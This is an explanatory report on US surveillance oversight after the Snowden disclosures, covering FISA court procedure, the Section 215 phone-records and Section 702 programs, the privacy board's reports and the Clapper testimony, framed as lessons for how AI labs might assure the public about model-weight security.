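# Transparency about classified surveillance after Snowden, and what it offers for assuring the public about AI lab security

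## What was secret before June 2013, and what was published afterwards?

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden had copied while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Readers learned, among other things, that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Over the next two years the US government began regularly publishing three kinds of documents about surveillance that otherwise stayed secret: reports by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Board), a five-seat federal body whose members have security clearances; redacted opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court); and yearly statistics from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies.

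All three are attempts at assurance, meaning evidence that lets an outsider judge a claim without seeing the secret facts behind it. Companies that build advanced AI face a similar problem. They tell the public that they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft by foreign states. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The companies cannot fully describe their defenses without helping the thieves.

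### The law and the court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Before it, presidents of both parties had ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority. Congress passed the act after revelations of widespread privacy violations in the Watergate era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024). The act created the surveillance court to hear the government's applications. The government must usually show probable cause that its target, the person or group whose communications it wants to collect, is a foreign power or an agent of one.

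The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven judges from sitting federal district judges. They serve for seven years alongside their normal caseloads and take turns on duty in Washington, a week at a time. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes their work step by step. The Justice Department sends a draft application about a week ahead. The court's staff lawyers look for weaknesses, often phone the department with questions, and write an analysis for the judge, who tells the government how he or she is inclined to rule. The government can then revise the application, ask for a hearing or withdraw. This back-and-forth partly explains the court's very high approval rate. By the court's own count, 24.4 percent of the matters submitted to it between July and September 2013 underwent substantive changes.

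No one has the job of arguing against the government at any point in the process, though since 2015 the court has sometimes appointed an outside adviser. Judges also hear only from the government when they approve an ordinary search warrant, but the subject of an ordinary search finds out about it and can challenge it afterwards. The subject of a FISA order almost never can, and the Board believed that no defendant had ever obtained the application behind one. Former judges of the court told the Board that they had been comfortable with one-sided hearings about individual targets. But from 2004 on, the government also brought surveillance programs to the court, and the former judges said that opposing views would have helped them greatly when they ruled on new ones.

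### Records of calls and contents of messages

The 2013 disclosures centered on two of these programs. One relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the antiterrorism law of October 2001, which let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records. The government used it to collect phone records in bulk. Certain phone companies gave the NSA the date, time, duration and participating numbers of nearly every call they handled, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept these records for five years.

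Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008 and which expired on June 12, 2026, covered the contents of communications, such as emails and phone calls. Its targets had to be foreigners outside the United States and could not be U.S. persons, chiefly citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they were. Judges did not approve individual targets. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a certification to the FISA court, along with their procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collected. The court could approve the certification for up to a year. Its ruling on whether the procedures were lawful is called the certification opinion.

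Section 702 surveillance of a foreigner can also collect an American's email. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) gives the example of John Target, an invented foreigner who lives abroad and uses an American email company. The NSA learns that he uses his account to communicate about terrorism and approves the address for collection. The FBI passes the address to the company, which must hand over every message to or from it. Suppose a woman in Ohio who went to university with him writes to ask how he is. Her email enters the government's database, although nobody targeted her and no judge saw her name. The agencies call this incidental collection. The FBI may receive a copy of the data. Months later, an FBI agent who has become interested in the woman searches the data for her email address. This search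 of communications already collected, called a query, brings up her message to John Target. Rules limit when the agent may do this, but they have not generally required a warrant.

The intelligence agencies stress, in their booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, that a query can only turn up communications they already hold lawfully. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits, calls such a query a "backdoor search." A target need not be suspected of terrorism or any other wrongdoing. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026) gives the example of a foreign journalist in London with sources in the British government, whose American friends, relatives and colleagues have their messages collected along with his. The two sides mostly agree about how the surveillance works, but disagree about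 whether the government needs fresh permission to search for the messages of an American who wrote to the foreigner it targeted.

### Oversight behind closed doors

Before 2013, the surveillance court and the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses of Congress oversaw the phone-records program, but none of them could discuss it in public.

From late 2001 the NSA collected phone records on the President's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the surveillance court to approve the collection under Section 215, which by then required reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The government's lawyers conceded that a "substantial portion" of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all the records were relevant because the government's method of finding terrorists in the data depended on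 having it in bulk. On May 24, 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order, with no opinion explaining why. The court then renewed its approval about every ninety days.

An opposing lawyer might have raised a separate privacy statute that restricts when phone companies may give customer records to the government. The government's memorandum did not discuss that statute, and the government raised it with the court only in late 2008. For seven years, the court approved the program without writing even a secret opinion that explained its reasons. The first judicial opinion to explain the reading of "relevant" that covered nearly everyone's calls is dated August 29, 2013, almost three months after the program became public.

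Congress knew some of this. The intelligence and judiciary committees received briefings, the first order and the application behind it. Other members could read neither document. Before Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011, the executive branch prepared a five-page paper for these other members. They could read it in a secure room for a limited time, but could not photocopy it or take their notes away. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not make the paper available to the full House. The paper contained no legal analysis. It mentioned technical compliance problems, but not the court's 2009 finding that the NSA had never adequately designed its systems to follow the court's rules.

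Members who knew could only hint. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, told the Senate that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." Julian Sanchez, who followed the surveillance debates closely and wrote for the Cato Institute, concluded that Wyden probably meant location tracking. The Board later noted that location was the one piece of call data the government was not collecting under Section 215.

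### Wyden's question to Clapper

Wyden tried a different approach on March 12, 2013, at an open hearing with James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. The year before, the NSA's director had publicly denied that his agency kept "dossiers" on millions of Americans. Wyden said he did not know what a dossier was in this context, and asked Clapper whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered. When Wyden pressed him, Clapper said "Not wittingly," adding that the agency might collect some inadvertently. The answer drew almost no reaction at the time, according to *James Clapper’s testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

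The first Snowden story appeared twelve weeks later, and Clapper began to explain his answer. On June 6 he said he had meant that the NSA does not "voyeuristically" go through citizens' emails, though he had not mentioned email at the hearing. On June 8 he told NBC that a plain yes or no had not been possible and that he had picked the "least most untruthful" reply. He gave a different explanation in a letter of June 21, 2013, to Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee. He wrote that he had been thinking about the contents of communications under Section 702 and "simply didn't think of Section 215." He called his answer "clearly erroneous" and apologized. His office released the letter on July 2, as Roll Call reported in *Clapper Apologizes for Erroneous Testimony to Congress* (2013). The letter is hard to reconcile with the NBC interview, because he presumably had the truth in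 mind if he was choosing the least untruthful reply.

Wyden (2013) said in *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper’s Statements About Collection on Americans* that he had sent the question a day in advance. Robert Litt, a lawyer in Clapper's office, said Clapper had not had a chance to review it, in remarks quoted in Outside the Beltway's *James Clapper Tells Congress He Testified Falsely Because, ‘I Forgot’*. Bob Turner of the University of Virginia told Contorno that Wyden was at fault for making Clapper choose between lying to Congress and disclosing secrets. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center responded to this kind of defense by saying that officials often put off such questions until a closed session. According to Wyden, Clapper had declined to answer other questions at the same hearing.

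Even if Clapper really did forget, what followed is still damaging. According to his own letter, his staff acknowledged the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but nobody corrected it in public for three months. Clapper wrote that he could now acknowledge it openly because the government had declassified the program's existence. The senators on the committee already knew the truth, so, as Goitein pointed out, it was the public he misled. The public had no way to check the answer, and the officials who knew it was false regarded the correction as classified, conditions under which even an honest official's reassurance is worth little.

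### What came out, and why

On June 5, 2013, the Guardian revealed the phone-records program. Within days readers also learned of PRISM, which the government used to obtain communications from American internet companies under Section 702. The government soon confirmed both programs. In another form of Section 702 collection, which the agencies call upstream, the NSA obtained communications in transit with help from the companies that run the main internet and telephone lines.

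On June 12 thirteen senators asked the Board to investigate and to report in unclassified form, though the Board had barely started work. Congress had made it an independent agency in 2007, but it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman, David Medine, took office a week before the first story. In January 2014 the Board reported on the phone records program and concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for it. It reported on Section 702 that July. For the July report it asked the agencies to declassify additional facts, and they released many.

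In August 2013 President Obama ordered a review of his own, directing Clapper to form a Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. Its five members included Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief. Their December 2013 report ran to about 300 pages and made 46 recommendations. One was that the government stop storing Americans' phone records and leave them with the phone companies or another private party. The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was disappointed and objected that mass surveillance is no better when private servers hold the data.

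In August 2013 ODNI opened a website, IC on the Record, where it posted thousands of pages, and the surveillance court began posting orders and filings on its own site. The government released some of these documents in response to Freedom of Information Act lawsuits that the two civil liberties groups had filed years before Snowden's leaks. The Board thought the releases had improved public understanding, but it cautioned against reading too much into them, because nearly all of them concerned programs that had already leaked. Disclosing more about those programs did the agencies little harm, so the releases were poor evidence of what officials would publish about a program that nobody had exposed.

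Some evidence on that question predates the leaks. In March 2012 the government published its rules for how the National Counterterrorism Center could use other agencies' databases. Journalists and advocacy groups examined the rules in detail, and the Board, once it had members, asked for classified briefings about them. The Board cited the publication as an example of disclosure that had not damaged national security. So agencies could publish the rules of a sensitive program without a leak forcing them to, at least when they had written those rules in unclassified form from the start.

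Early in 2015, ODNI issued its *Principles of Intelligence Transparency*, which commit the agencies to explaining their work to the public and publishing information on their own initiative, while protecting sources and methods. The principles are policy, which a later director could drop, whereas the USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed in June 2015, is law. The act ended bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term, such as a phone number. The act also instructed the surveillance court to appoint an outside adviser in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless the judge finds this inappropriate.

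The act also made two recent practices mandatory. The executive branch must review every significant opinion of the court for declassification and publish as much as it can. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) must publish yearly counts of how the government uses its surveillance powers, which it had begun to do in June 2014. Rulings can still take months to be published. The court approved the renewed Section 702 certifications on March 18, 2025, and the public version of its ruling came out on September 12, according to *ODNI Releases 13th Annual Intelligence Community Transparency Report*.

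| Publication | Who writes it | Who decides what is redacted | What law requires it | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board reports | The Board's members and staff (in 2026, the staff alone) | The intelligence agencies, through a classification review | The Board's founding statute (42 U.S.C. § 2000ee), as far as classification allows | No fixed schedule for reports on particular programs; on Section 702, in 2014, 2023 and 2026 |
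| Surveillance court opinions | The court's judges | The executive branch, through declassification review | USA FREEDOM Act, for significant opinions | Irregularly; the certification opinion normally once a year, often months after the ruling |
| Annual statistical report | ODNI | ODNI, with the agencies that supply the counts | USA FREEDOM Act | Every year since 2014 |

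## What did the privacy board's report on phone records establish?

After the leaks of June 2013, officials defended the bulk collection of phone records by citing terrorism cases in which they said it had helped. The evidence was classified, so the public could not judge the claim. The privacy board could read the evidence, and it published its findings in January 2014. Three of its five members concluded that the program was unlawful and had done very little to protect the country.

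### The Board's powers

Under its founding statute, *42 USC 2000ee*, the Board reviews the executive branch's counterterrorism actions and checks that privacy and civil liberties receive due weight. The President appoints a full-time chairman and four other members, and the Senate confirms them. They serve six-year terms, and at most three may belong to the same party. Three members make a quorum, which the Board lost in 2025 when the White House removed its Democratic members.

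The statute entitles the Board to any relevant document in any executive agency, classified or not, and lets it interview any federal official. The only exception is for covert actions. The agencies must help members and staff get security clearances quickly.

The Board has few ways to force anyone to give it information. It cannot issue a subpoena itself, but a majority of its members can ask the Attorney General to issue one. Within thirty days, the Attorney General must either do so or refuse in writing and notify the judiciary committees of Congress. The subpoena can only go to people and companies outside the federal agencies. If an agency withholds something, the Board complains to the head of that agency. The U.S. Code requires the agency head to provide access but gives the Board no way to enforce this in court. The Board must publish as much of its work as it can while protecting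 classified information, and it relies on the agencies to declassify the facts it wants to use.

An earlier version of the Board was even less independent, because it sat inside the White House. Critics saw it as a "presidential appendage," according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Hatch, 2012), a paper for the Congressional Research Service. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 and accused the White House of trying to control the contents of a report.

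### Seven months of work

On June 21, 2013, nine days after the thirteen senators wrote to the Board, its members met President Obama, who also asked for a review. In July House Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi asked the Board to examine the surveillance court as well. In January 2014 the Board still had just two permanent employees, and its four part-time members could work only sixty days a year.

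The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board took classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA, the Justice Department and ODNI. Its members watched the NSA demonstrate the phone-records system, and read secret court opinions and reports by inspectors general. They spoke to companies that had received orders from the surveillance court. They also heard from government lawyers, former judges of that court and critics of the program at a public workshop in July and a public hearing in November. The Board wrote that the agencies had cooperated fully.

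Before publishing, the Board asked the court's staff to check its description of the court and the intelligence agencies to check the facts in its passages on the program's effectiveness. It did not show either of them its conclusions for these checks. It did, however, brief senior White House staff on its tentative conclusions on December 5, send the White House near-final chapters starting on January 3, and meet the President and Vice President on January 8.

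The report also went through a classification review. The Board said that none of the resulting changes affected its analysis or recommendations, and that nobody outside the Board reviewed their substance. Readers cannot confirm this without seeing what the reviewers removed. But the published version still says that the government ran an unlawful program for years with little benefit, which is presumably the passage an agency would most have wanted to cut.

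### From one phone number to 420,000

NSA analysts could search the phone records only by starting from a particular phone number, called a seed. One of twenty-two designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's orders. The analyst then saw every number that had been in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those numbers, and every number in contact with that second group. The NSA called this process contact chaining and each step a hop.

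The Board worked out how quickly such a chain grows. Suppose that the seed has been in contact with 75 numbers, and that each number reached at one step leads to 75 new ones at the next:

- after one step, 75 numbers
- after two steps, 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers
- after three steps, 5,625 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

The example assumes that no two people in the chain share a contact. Friends and colleagues do, so a real chain with 75 contacts per number would grow more slowly. But a single busy number, such as an airline's, can add thousands of callers at once. The NSA was allowed to remove some high-volume numbers to limit this.

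In 2012 the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically for every approved seed and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store." The NSA used around 300 seeds that year, and the Board estimated that the store would hold records involving more than 120 million phone numbers as a result. Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers under no suspicion, and the court's orders did not require a log of those searches. So the suspicion rule, which government lawyers had called the program's cornerstone safeguard, protected people only until someone within three steps of them became a seed.

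Elisebeth Cook, one of the two dissenting members, thought this kind of arithmetic was misleading. She wrote that people saw the information of less than 0.0001 percent of individuals, or fewer than one in a million. The records also came without names. Cook's figure and the Board's can both be right, because the Board counted the phone numbers a search could reach and Cook counted the people whose records somebody looked at. All five members agreed that the NSA should immediately give up the third step. In the Board's example, that reduces the phone numbers reached at the last step from more than 420,000 to 5,625.

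### Twelve success stories

In the summer of 2013 the intelligence agencies listed fifty-four terrorism-related events in which Section 215 or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story." Twelve of them involved Section 215. The Board studied the classified material on all twelve and asked the agencies what the phone records had added to each case, and whether investigators could have learned the same thing less intrusively. The FBI could already demand a suspect's call records from a phone company with a subpoena or a national security letter, an administrative demand that needs no judge's approval.

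Bulk collection did have advantages over such requests. The NSA could search its own database almost instantly. It had five years of records, whereas phone companies had to keep theirs for only eighteen months. It could also see the contacts of a suspect's contacts, which an investigator requesting records one number at a time might never look up. The Board looked for cases in which any of these advantages had mattered. It sorted the twelve cases by the kind of help that phone records can give, placing some in more than one category.

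| Kind of help | Cases | The Board's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 | Saved investigators from following false leads |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 | In nearly every case, repeated what the FBI had learned in other ways |
| Ranking leads in an urgent investigation | 4 | Did not help to disrupt an attack in any of them |
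| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found him anyway |
| Learning that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 | No known instance |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | No known instance |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | No known instance |

The case officials cited most often was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and agents followed him as he drove to New York. Zazi found out about the investigation, flew home and dropped the plan. The phone database produced one result, a previously unknown number for an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin. But the FBI already knew of Medunjanin and his part in the plot. He was not arrested until January 2010, so the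 speed of the database search made no apparent difference.

Two other publicized cases followed the same pattern. One involved an early-stage plot against the New York Stock Exchange, and the other involved David Headley, a Chicago man who helped plan the 2008 attack on Mumbai. In both, the NSA searched the phone records after other methods had identified the suspects, and gave the FBI numbers that the FBI was also obtaining itself.

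The Board found no case "involving a threat to the United States" in which the phone records had tangibly changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The quoted qualifier matters because the program's strongest case concerned money sent to a group in Somalia.

Officials also argued that the program could have prevented the attacks of September 11, 2001. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not have his number, so it did not know he was in the United States. The Board answered that the NSA did have the safe house's number, and that the government could have asked American phone companies for records of calls to it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a visa to enter the United States, and did not tell the FBI. Rachel Brand, the other dissenter, still thought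 the database could have been instrumental in stopping the attacks. She cited Michael Morell, who had just served on Obama's Review Group and wrote that the data "would likely have prevented 9/11."

Some officials compared the program to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The Board pointed out that the program had given no warning of the attempted attacks on the New York subway, on an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and on Times Square in 2010. This is suggestive, but seven years is a short time to judge a tool meant for rare catastrophes. The Board's answer about al-Mihdhar is more convincing, because it shows how investigators could have obtained the crucial record without collecting everyone else's.

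### Basaaly Moalin

In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia that it associated with the terrorist organization al-Shabaab. It found an indirect connection in the phone records between this number and one in San Diego, and told the FBI. The FBI identified the San Diego user as Basaaly Moalin. It had investigated him some years earlier and closed the case for lack of information, but now it reopened the case. In 2013 a jury convicted Moalin and three other men of providing funds to al-Shabaab, though nobody accused them of planning an attack.

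The Board accepted that the NSA's tip had prompted the investigation, and called this the only case in which the program had demonstrably helped to identify an unknown suspect. It doubted that the tip had been necessary, because the San Diego number had already come up in other FBI investigations, and the NSA had started from one known foreign number, whose calls it could have requested specifically. But an ordinary request normally shows only a number's direct contacts, and this link was indirect. The Board conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to find the connection.

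Moalin and the others appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which ruled in September 2020. The judges held that the government had violated FISA by collecting Moalin's phone records in bulk. They said it might also have violated the Constitution, but did not decide that question. They upheld the convictions because, after reading the classified record, they were satisfied that the collection had not tainted the evidence at trial. They added that any different impression created by officials' public statements did not fit that record, so they too found that officials had exaggerated, this time about the program's best case.

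### The legal finding and the dissents

The majority consisted of the chairman, David Medine, with James Dempsey and Patricia Wald. They gave four reasons why Section 215 did not authorize the program:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Nearly everyone's calls could count as "relevant" to an investigation only on a circular and unlimited reading of the word.
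- The statute covered records that a company already had, but the court ordered companies to hand over new records every day for the next ninety days.
- The statute let the FBI obtain records, and did not mention the NSA.

The majority also found that the program violated the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which the government had not discussed in its 2006 application. Supporters of the program argued that Congress had approved the government's reading of Section 215 by extending the section unchanged. The majority answered that an extension cannot override a law's plain words, and that voters cannot hold their representatives to account for a reading they have never heard of.

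The members were less divided on the Constitution. All five accepted that the government could rely on *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court's 1979 decision that the Constitution does not protect the numbers a person dials. The majority added that no court had decided that case, or any like it, with a program of this scope and duration in mind.

Brand and Cook both thought the government's reading of Section 215 was reasonable, and noted that more than a dozen judges had accepted it. Brand argued that the courts would settle the question, and that the Board had little to add because it had not heard full legal argument from both sides. She considered it "unnecessary and gratuitous" to tell intelligence officers that they had been breaking the law for years, since the majority wanted to end the program on policy grounds anyway. She feared that such criticism would make the agencies timid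 until the next attack, when the public would blame them for it. She valued the database mainly because it would be available in an emergency, and she opposed closing it without an adequate alternative.

Cook objected that the majority judged the program mainly by whether it had stopped attacks. She thought the program was also useful for ranking leads quickly, confirming information from other sources and ruling out an American connection. She complained that the legal analysis had taken up the whole staff's time and delayed the report on Section 702. But she agreed that the executive branch had not yet shown that the program, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy.

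All five members of the Board supported ten of its twelve recommendations, although they split three to two over whether the program was lawful and whether to close it. They wanted the NSA to delete the records after three years instead of five, and to send its findings of suspicion to the surveillance court for review. They also wanted outside lawyers to argue before the court in important cases. The two dissenters, Brand and Cook, opposed closing the program and also rejected the recommendation that the government always publish its interpretation of the laws under which it conducts surveillance affecting Americans. Brand did not believe that an intelligence program, or the legal case for it, had to be public to be legitimate.

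The courts settled the statutory question, as Brand had predicted, and the appeals courts that considered it agreed with the board's majority. The Second Circuit in New York ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion in Moalin's case five years later.

### How bulk collection ended

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act sixteen months after the report appeared, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk in November 2015. The Board was only one of several influences on this. Before the leaks, its part-time members had made the 2008 law containing Section 702 their priority, so without Snowden they probably would not have reported on Section 215 then, if ever.

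Obama's Review Group also reported to him before the Board published its report. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, the group concluded in December 2013 that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks." That month one federal judge found the program probably unconstitutional and another upheld it. On January 17, 2014, six days before the Board's report came out, Obama announced that he wanted the government to stop holding the records. He also limited searches to two steps from the seed and required the court's approval for each seed, except in emergencies. The published report came too late to influence these decisions, but the Board's private advice may have influenced them, because the drafts it sent to the White House recommended similar limits.

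The report received plenty of attention in Congress. Medine presented it to the House Judiciary Committee on February 4, 2014 (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). Eight days later the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing devoted to it, published as *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014). Yet in November 2014 the Senate blocked a bill to end bulk collection.

The main change over the next seven months was the approaching deadline. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015. Until then, supporters of the program could keep it going by blocking bills. Now they needed a majority to renew it, and the Second Circuit had just ruled that the existing wording did not authorize it. The deadline and the ruling explain the timing much better than the Board's report does. The report deprived supporters of their best argument, because after January 2014 anyone who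 claimed that the program had foiled plots had to deal with a case-by-case review by people who had seen the files.

### The replacement program

Congress did not fully adopt the Board's central recommendation. The Board had wanted the government to rely on its existing powers, such as subpoenas. The USA FREEDOM Act instead created a system that let the NSA obtain phone companies' records within two steps of a suspicious number if the surveillance court approved.

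The Board reviewed this system in a February 2020 report, which it issued in classified and unclassified versions. The unclassified version included several important facts that the government had never disclosed. The program had cost more than $100 million over about three years, and the NSA had struggled with data errors and rule violations that recurred after each fix. The NSA suspended the program in early 2019.

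For that money the NSA produced fifteen intelligence reports, at nearly $7 million each. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led agents to look into a person, but they decided no further action was necessary. The other contained new information about a phone number the authorities already knew, and led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The public version of the board's report does not reveal the subject of that investigation or how it ended, as the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *$100M NSA effort generates few leads* pointed out.

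These results fit the Board's 2014 judgment that phone records gathered this way mostly duplicate what the FBI can find out for itself. They do not prove it, because the replacement was narrower than the original program and communications technology had changed since the original began. The Board's report attributes part of the poor yield to that change. The government acknowledged that the replacement had been of limited value, but the Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the legal authority for it, which expired on March 15, 2020.

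## Why did the privacy board's three reports on Section 702 reach different conclusions?

The Board has reviewed Section 702 three times, in July 2014, September 2023 and April 2026. Each time the reviewers concluded that the program helped protect the country. The reports differed mainly over queries, the searches of collected data for Americans' messages. In 2014 two of the five members wanted a court to approve such searches. In 2023 three of the five did, so court approval became the Board's recommendation. In 2026 the Board's staff, working under its one remaining member, worried instead that the FBI might be searching too little.

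| | July 2014 | September 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed it | All five members, with separate statements on some points | Three members; two dissented | The staff, under one member, without a vote |
| Access | Classified files and briefings; public hearings | Classified files and briefings; a public forum | Classified files and briefings |
| Notable new facts | How upstream collection works | Tens of thousands of improper FBI searches about civil unrest | A rise in FBI searches about political, media and religious figures |
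| Value of the program | Valuable and effective | The country is safer with it | The country is safer with it |
| Searches for Americans | Close to the constitutional limit; no agreement on a remedy | A court should approve before officials read the results | The new rules appear to work; the FBI may be searching too little |
| Recommendations | Ten | Nineteen | No numbered list; a call to fund better FBI systems |

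### A lawful core with three weak points

In January 2014 the board's five members had split over phone records, but in July they agreed that the core of Section 702 was lawful. This time the statute itself set out the program's basic structure, and Congress had debated it in public, as the Board noted in a passage that the law firm Hunton quoted.

Section 702 had also produced better results than the phone records program. The NSA had used it to intercept Najibullah Zazi's emails to an al-Qaeda courier, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote that without this first tip his subway plot "might have succeeded." The Board knew of about thirty cases in which Section 702 had revealed a previously unknown terrorist or plot, compared with one for the phone records. The Cato Institute's Eddington (2026), in *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*,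 accepts the Zazi case but calls it the only well-documented one in which Section 702 helped prevent an attack inside the United States. He adds that British intelligence allegedly gave the NSA the courier's email address.

The Board found no intentional abuse, but it had doubts about whether the program was constitutional. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and whether a search is reasonable depends on weighing the government's need for it against the intrusion on privacy. The Board thought three features of the program brought it close to being unreasonable.

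In 2014, nobody knew how many Americans' messages the government was collecting under Section 702, so the Board had little evidence of the program's effect on privacy to weigh against its value. The Board asked the NSA to start taking measurements that would give some idea of the number, but the 2026 staff report still contains no estimate.

The Board was also uneasy about a form of upstream collection in which the NSA picked up messages that mentioned a target's email address but were not to or from the target. A message between two people suspected of nothing could end up in the database because one of them had typed the address. The NSA stopped the practice in 2017. Congress banned it the following year but left the government a way to restart it. A 2024 law removed that option, and the government told the Board's staff that it had never resumed the practice.

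The remaining doubt was about queries, which are searches of messages already collected. The government may collect a foreigner's messages without a warrant because he is a foreigner abroad. That reason does not obviously justify letting an FBI agent search those messages for an American who wrote to him and read what she wrote. David Medine and Patricia Wald wanted agencies to get the surveillance court's approval before searching for an American's name or address, but no other member joined them. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Cook thought a supervisor's approval was enough when an FBI agent working on an ordinary crime wanted to read the results.

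Reactions to the report were mixed. ZwillGen (2014), another law firm, commended it as one of the most detailed descriptions of the program that any part of the government had released. Kevin Bankston (2014), policy director of the Open Technology Institute, criticized it in *The PCLOB's New Report on NSA Surveillance is a Disappointment*. Like other critics, he could compare it with the January report.

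### Three votes for court approval

By 2023 all five of the Board's members had changed since 2014, and the new members had facts that their predecessors had lacked. In 2014 the FBI did not count its searches for Americans. In 2023 the Board reported that the FBI had made close to five million of them between 2019 and 2022. The majority found little justification for these searches, a finding the ACLU stressed when it applauded the report. The Board also disclosed that the FBI had broken the rules in tens of thousands of searches related to civil unrest over about a year starting in November 2020. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, singled out this disclosure in a statement with a coalition of allies.

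The majority were the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. They recommended that officials who searched for an American and got a result should need the surveillance court's approval to read it, except in limited cases such as emergencies. Most searches find nothing, so most would never reach a judge. In a foreign intelligence case, the judge would ask whether the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, rather than require probable cause. Agents already had to meet this standard, but under the proposal somebody outside the agency would decide whether they had met it.

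The five million figure is weaker evidence than it looks. About 3.2 million of those searches were made in the first half of 2021, almost all by a single FBI employee who was checking possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff explained this in a footnote in 2026. The searches about civil unrest are better evidence, because they are close to what people fear from a secret database. The FBI's record with an earlier rule is also better evidence. Since 2018 the law had required the FBI to obtain a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only for criminal investigations. By September 2023 it had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases where it should have.

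The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, agreed that the program was valuable and that the FBI had misused it, but they objected to requiring court approval for searches for Americans. Agents often run these searches at the start of an inquiry to find out whether a tip is worth pursuing, when they may have little to show a judge. The dissenters expected court approval to slow the searches so much that it would cripple the part of the program that protects Americans at home. They also thought the FBI's own reforms were working and preferred to build on those.

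Neither side could test its prediction, because nobody had ever run the program with court approval for queries. The two sides also disagreed about whether querying an American's name is a new intrusion on that person. If it is, American law would usually require a judge's approval.

The courts have not settled this. The Board's staff pointed out in 2026 that three federal appeals courts have held that incidental collection itself needs no warrant. But in February 2025 a federal district court ruled that searching the collected data for information about an American requires a warrant, unless a recognized exception applies. That ruling was on appeal as of April 2026. Eddington cites it as the most direct answer any judge has given to the constitutional question. The staff did not mention the ruling, though they quoted an earlier appeals court decision in the same case.

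### The staff's case that the reforms worked

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and sided with the dissenters. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act relied on checks inside the executive branch rather than court approval, and the FBI had already adopted several of those checks. An agent must write down why a search for an American is likely to find foreign intelligence, and a supervisor or FBI lawyer must approve it in advance. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The act also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

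Two years later the Board's staff found that these checks appeared to be working. Audits showed that 98.66 percent of the FBI's searches for information about Americans followed the rules in the first year after the act passed. The staff cautioned that it was too early for a full assessment. They also warned against comparing this rate with earlier ones, because the older audits had covered only a sample of FBI offices.

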